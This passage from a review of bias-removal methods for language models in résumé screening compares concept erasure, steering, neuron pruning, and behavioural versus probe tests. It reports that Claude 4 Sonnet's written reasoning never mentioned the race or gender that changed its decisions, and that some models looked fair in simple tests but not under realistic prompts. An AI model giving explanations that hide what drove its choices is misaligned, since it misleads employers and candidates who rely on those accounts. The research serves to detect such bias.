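The poor transfer between prompts needs another explanation, and several differences between the two methods could provide one. Nguyen and Tan trained a 500-dimensional subspace to reproduce decisions on one prompt template. A subspace that large can easily include features of the template or of the applicant's qualifications, and averaging them may have made the model reject almost everyone in the other format. Karvonen and Marks remove one direction per attribute and average over 116 scenarios, so the peculiarities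 of any one scenario have little effect. They fit on synthetic prompts and tested on real résumés partly because Nguyen and Tan had found poor transfer.

Where the edit is made probably matters too. Editing only the last token at layer 10 of 18 leaves the applicant's name unchanged, so attention in the remaining layers can read it again. Editing every token at every layer prevents this to the extent that the chosen direction captures the concept. The models also differ in size by a factor of four or more. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to tell which matters most. The most informative test would be to apply the simple edit to Gemma 2B, using Nguyen and Tan's prompts and score.

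### Finding the concept with even less labelling

Cyberey (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, also extracts a direction for gender without labelled data, using probability weighting instead. The method then uses each hidden state's projection on this direction to control how far to steer the model's predictions. It reduced gender bias and also worked for race. It aims to control the predictions, which is a weaker goal than making gender unreadable.

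*Fairness Pruning*, from July 2026, looks for single neurons instead of directions. It runs a model on pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in a demographic attribute, and records which neurons in the MLP layers activate differently. The experiments cover models of up to 3 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2. So far they focus on locating bias and leave most of the work on reducing it for later.

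Both methods, like the three above, avoid token-level labels, but they still need a way to bring out the concept, such as a list of gendered words or a pair of prompts. This is easy for race and gender, because changing a name is enough, but it would be much harder for a concept such as deception.

### Behavioural tests and probe tests

An employer can check an edit with a behavioural test, by changing the name on a résumé and comparing the model's answers, or with a probe test, by training a new classifier on the edited hidden states to see whether it can still predict gender. Karvonen and Marks report behavioural tests but no probe test. They say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, without necessarily removing every trace of them from the model, and a behavioural test measures that influence more directly.

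But passing it doesn't show that the concept is gone. In the example with *δ* = (1, 1), the edit left a difference of (−0.18, 0.71). If a screener scores candidates by four times the first number plus the second, this difference leaves the two groups' average scores equal. A probe that uses only the second number can still predict gender. The same model could use that number when it writes Maria's letter, or when the employer changes the prompt.

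The main finding of Karvonen and Marks is a good reason for caution here. Models with almost no gap in one behavioural test had a large one when a few paragraphs about the company were added to the prompt. Some of this change may come from where the cutoff for acceptance lies. Suppose the model's internal scores for candidates follow a normal distribution, and the average for women is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The same preference then produces a gap in acceptance rates of about 2 points if the model accepts 95% of candidates, and about 8 points if it accepts half.

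Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% under the realistic prompts. By the same calculation, that drop alone would have widened a gap of 2 points to less than 4, but the actual gap was 11, so the added text must also have changed how much race affected decisions. Testing an edit under one company's prompt therefore gives only limited assurance that it will work under another's, though this edit worked with both Meta and General Motors.

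In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks studied models that seemed unbiased in the simple tests, using sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced the choice between yes and no. Models in which more of these features concerned race or gender tended to show more bias later, under realistic prompts. They consider this pattern only suggestive, because they had few models and many ways of running the analysis. If it holds up, an employer could look at the hidden states to detect a bias before it appears in the answers.

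Reading the model's explanations cannot replace either test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model wrote out its reasoning each time but never mentioned race or gender. It described the same career as good enough in one version of the résumé and too old-fashioned in the other.

Probe tests also have limits. Liang and colleagues trained 80 gender classifiers in sequence, until the last was about 33% accurate, which is chance for three classes. They conclude that the hidden states no longer contain distinguishable information about gender, but they used a linear classifier and tested it on text like its training data. Results on StereoSet's gender questions improved only slightly, which shows that chance accuracy on a probe can mean little for behaviour. The weight *α*, which lets part of the original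 prediction through, is probably part of the reason the improvement was small.

Combining the two kinds of test would take little extra computation. Running the edited model on a few thousand résumés to compare its answers also produces the hidden states needed to fit a linear probe at each layer. If the probes fail and the answers don't depend on the name, the two results together would be much better evidence than either alone. If a probe succeeds and the answers are still fair, the employer knows that gender remains available in the hidden states and that new prompts need new tests.

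### When a model needs the concept

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that a model is fairer the less it represents race. It compares language models before and after alignment, the training meant to make them act in line with human values. Aligned models seem unbiased when asked about race directly, but they show stronger stereotypes than unaligned models in word association tests. The paper finds that aligned models often fail to represent race in their early layers when the context is ambiguous. It suggests that the models' safeguards are then not activated, and it proposes reducing the bias by encouraging models to represent race.

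Partially erasing race is risky because the model might lose the clear signal that triggers its safeguards but keep the weaker associations that influence its word choice. An edit that removed every trace of race would avoid this problem, because the safeguards would have nothing left to prevent. Toxicity is a more extreme case, since a model that can't recognize toxic text may also be unable to avoid writing it.

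The evidence in *Aligned but Blind* comes from alignment training, and editing the hidden states may have a different effect. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and the edit still shrank the gaps, so there was no sign that it disabled safeguards. But those tests measured only the yes or no decision, and word associations matter more in a letter.
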